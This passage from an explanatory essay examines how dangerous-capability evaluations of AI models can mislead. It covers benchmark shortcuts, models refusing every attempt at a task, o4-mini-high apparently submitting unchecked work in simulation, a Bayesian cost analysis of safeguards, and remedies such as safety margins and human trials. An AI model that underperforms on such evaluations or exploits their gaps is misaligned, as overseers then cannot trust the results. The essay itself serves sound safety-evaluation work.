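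Liu and colleagues also found more ordinary reasons for a missing or misleading score. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every attempt at one of the tasks. The researchers sensibly excluded refusals from the scores rather than counting them as failures, but this means the benchmark doesn't measure those models on that task. In a separate check, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a standard procedure, which worked in all three attempts. The model had done worse in simulation. The researchers suspect that in simulation it often submitted its work without checking it, while in the laboratory it received error messages until the instructions ran.

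The benchmark can also overstate how well models perform compared with people. Every model tested beat the median expert on each task, but the experts had to solve biology problems by programming, and many would normally have used a design tool or worked by hand.

### When each error changes the decision

A developer can make two mistakes. It can add safeguards to a harmless model, which costs money and blocks some legitimate users, such as medical researchers. Or it can release a dangerous model without them. Suppose the second mistake is 20 times as costly as the first, and let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing it without safeguards has an expected cost of 20*p*, and adding safeguards has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Safeguards are worth having when

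20*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/21

which is about 4.8%. This assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevented only half of the harm, the line would rise to 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

Suppose also that 20% of models like this one are dangerous, and that the developer runs a test that a model passes by showing the dangerous ability. The table applies Bayes' rule to three versions of the test. The last column shows the cost, for 1,000 such models, of adding safeguards after a pass and leaving them out after a failure.

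| Version of the test | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure | Cost for 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of dangerous models, passes 10% of harmless ones | 69% | 2.7% | 480 |
| Shortcuts common: misses 10%, passes 60% | 27% | 5.9% | 880 |
| Overlooks other routes: misses 40%, passes 10% | 60% | 10% | 1,680 |

In the first row, 20 of the 200 dangerous models fail the test and go without safeguards, which costs 400. Of the 800 harmless models, 80 get safeguards they don't need, which costs 80.

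Shortcuts lower the chance that a model that passes is dangerous from 69% to 27%, but both figures are far above the 4.8% threshold, so the developer should add safeguards either way. The larger problem is with models that fail. If the test misses 10% of dangerous models, a model that fails has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, and the developer can do without safeguards. If it misses 40%, the chance is 10%, and leaving them out is a mistake. When the test passes 10% of harmless models, the developer should add safeguards even after a failure if the miss rate is above 18%.

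Shortcuts also make a failure less reassuring. In the middle row, a model that fails the test still has a 5.9% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. Adding them to all 1,000 models without testing would cost 800, which is less than following a poor test costs in either of the last two rows.

These conclusions depend on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed danger were only twice as bad as a needless safeguard, safeguards would be justified when the chance of danger was above 1 in 3. A pass would then justify them at 69% but not at 27%, and no failure in this table would justify them. People who think safeguards are burdensome therefore have good reason to worry about shortcuts, while people who think the harm would be catastrophic have more reason to worry about missed routes. Vaccaro and colleagues take the second view and want researchers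 to treat a missed danger as worse than a false alarm.

Some decisions by developers fit this reasoning. Anthropic described its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because the model's better test results meant the company could no longer confidently rule out the danger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives a similar reason for tightening security around the then-unreleased model Astra. Preliminary results in August were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, so it paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet its stricter requirements.

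Other decisions rest on a model's failures. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, this conclusion rests mostly on the model's failure to provide expert-level ideas, strategic judgement and well-calibrated advice in tests with people. The review warns that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a model gave valuable help in a quarter of sessions, there would be a 42% chance (0.75³) that none of three experts with one session each received it. The tests also looked for the qualities of a good human specialist, and a model might replace a specialist without having all of them.

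### Four remedies and their limits

One remedy is to test for the outcome and leave the method open. This works best in cybersecurity, where an evaluator can set up a realistic system and check whether the agent broke in. A model that breaks in by an unexpected route passes, as it should. But the grader has to recognise the outcome correctly, and an attack on a test system may not work against a real one with better defences.

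In biology, evaluators have to replace the dangerous outcome with a harmless one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking how well this stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by requiring it to explain more than 25% of the variation. A stand-in could meet that requirement and still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers also can't test whether the stand-in predicts success at the dangerous task itself.

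A safety margin means acting before a model reaches the level that would be dangerous. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. A margin helps when a model falls slightly short of the threshold on the route being tested, but it does little when a model takes another route, because that model may score close to zero. Margins also make shortcuts a bigger problem, because a lower threshold is easier to reach with one. All three models that O'Brien and colleagues tested without the questions would have triggered an alarm set at 50% on WMDP-Bio.

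Developers have found it hard to say how large a margin should be. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer and could not predict one with confidence using its existing techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

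Trials with people also leave the method open, and they include the kind of person the threshold is about. Their main drawback is time, since a large trial can take months to plan and run, and the developer may have released a stronger model by then. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores and running further trials only for spot checks and worrying cases. That would be much cheaper, but it would bring back the problem of shortcuts. If a new model's scores rose because it had learned to exploit the answer options, the estimated uplift would rise too. The estimate would also miss any dangerous ability that no benchmark covers.

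The last remedy is to require evidence about how a model failed before trusting a low score. Evaluators would check whether it refused, lacked a tool, ran out of time or stopped at a step it could have avoided. They would then remove the obstacle and test again, as animal researchers do. In the same review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in writing before answering. It still thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

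The objection to this remedy is that nobody can complete it, because showing why a model failed by one route doesn't show that every other route is closed. If evaluators demanded proof that every route was closed, they would never accept a low score, every model would get the strictest safeguards, and the tests would no longer affect any decision. A workable version would demand more evidence when more depends on the model's failure. In the example above, the evaluators would need good reason to believe that the test misses fewer than 18% of dangerous models. They could estimate part of that rate by giving the test to models already known to have the ability, perhaps after training them to reach the outcome in unusual ways, though this would cover only the ways the evaluators had thought of.

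It is also becoming harder to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk of misalignment raises a similar concern about how far to trust a reassuring result.

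### Whether the route matters once harm is shown

Some people would say that the route stops mattering once a model has caused the harm or clearly enabled it. If novices can do something dangerous with a model that they can't do without it, the developer needs safeguards, and a long study of the model's internal workings would only delay them. The wording of the thresholds supports this view. So does comparing the consequences of acting and waiting, since the danger remains while the developer investigates.

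This is right about whether to act, as long as people have observed the harm itself rather than a proxy for it. A passed exam or a crashed test server is only indirect evidence, and the route the AI took helps show how far the result applies to real targets.

The route also affects which safeguards will work. Removing hazardous text from the training data can protect against a model that relies on what it learned in training, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information given to them. If a trial showed that novices succeeded because the model found and explained published documents, filtering its training data would do little to stop them. The developer would have to restrict what the model does with such documents. A developer who knew only that the novices had succeeded might choose the wrong safeguard.
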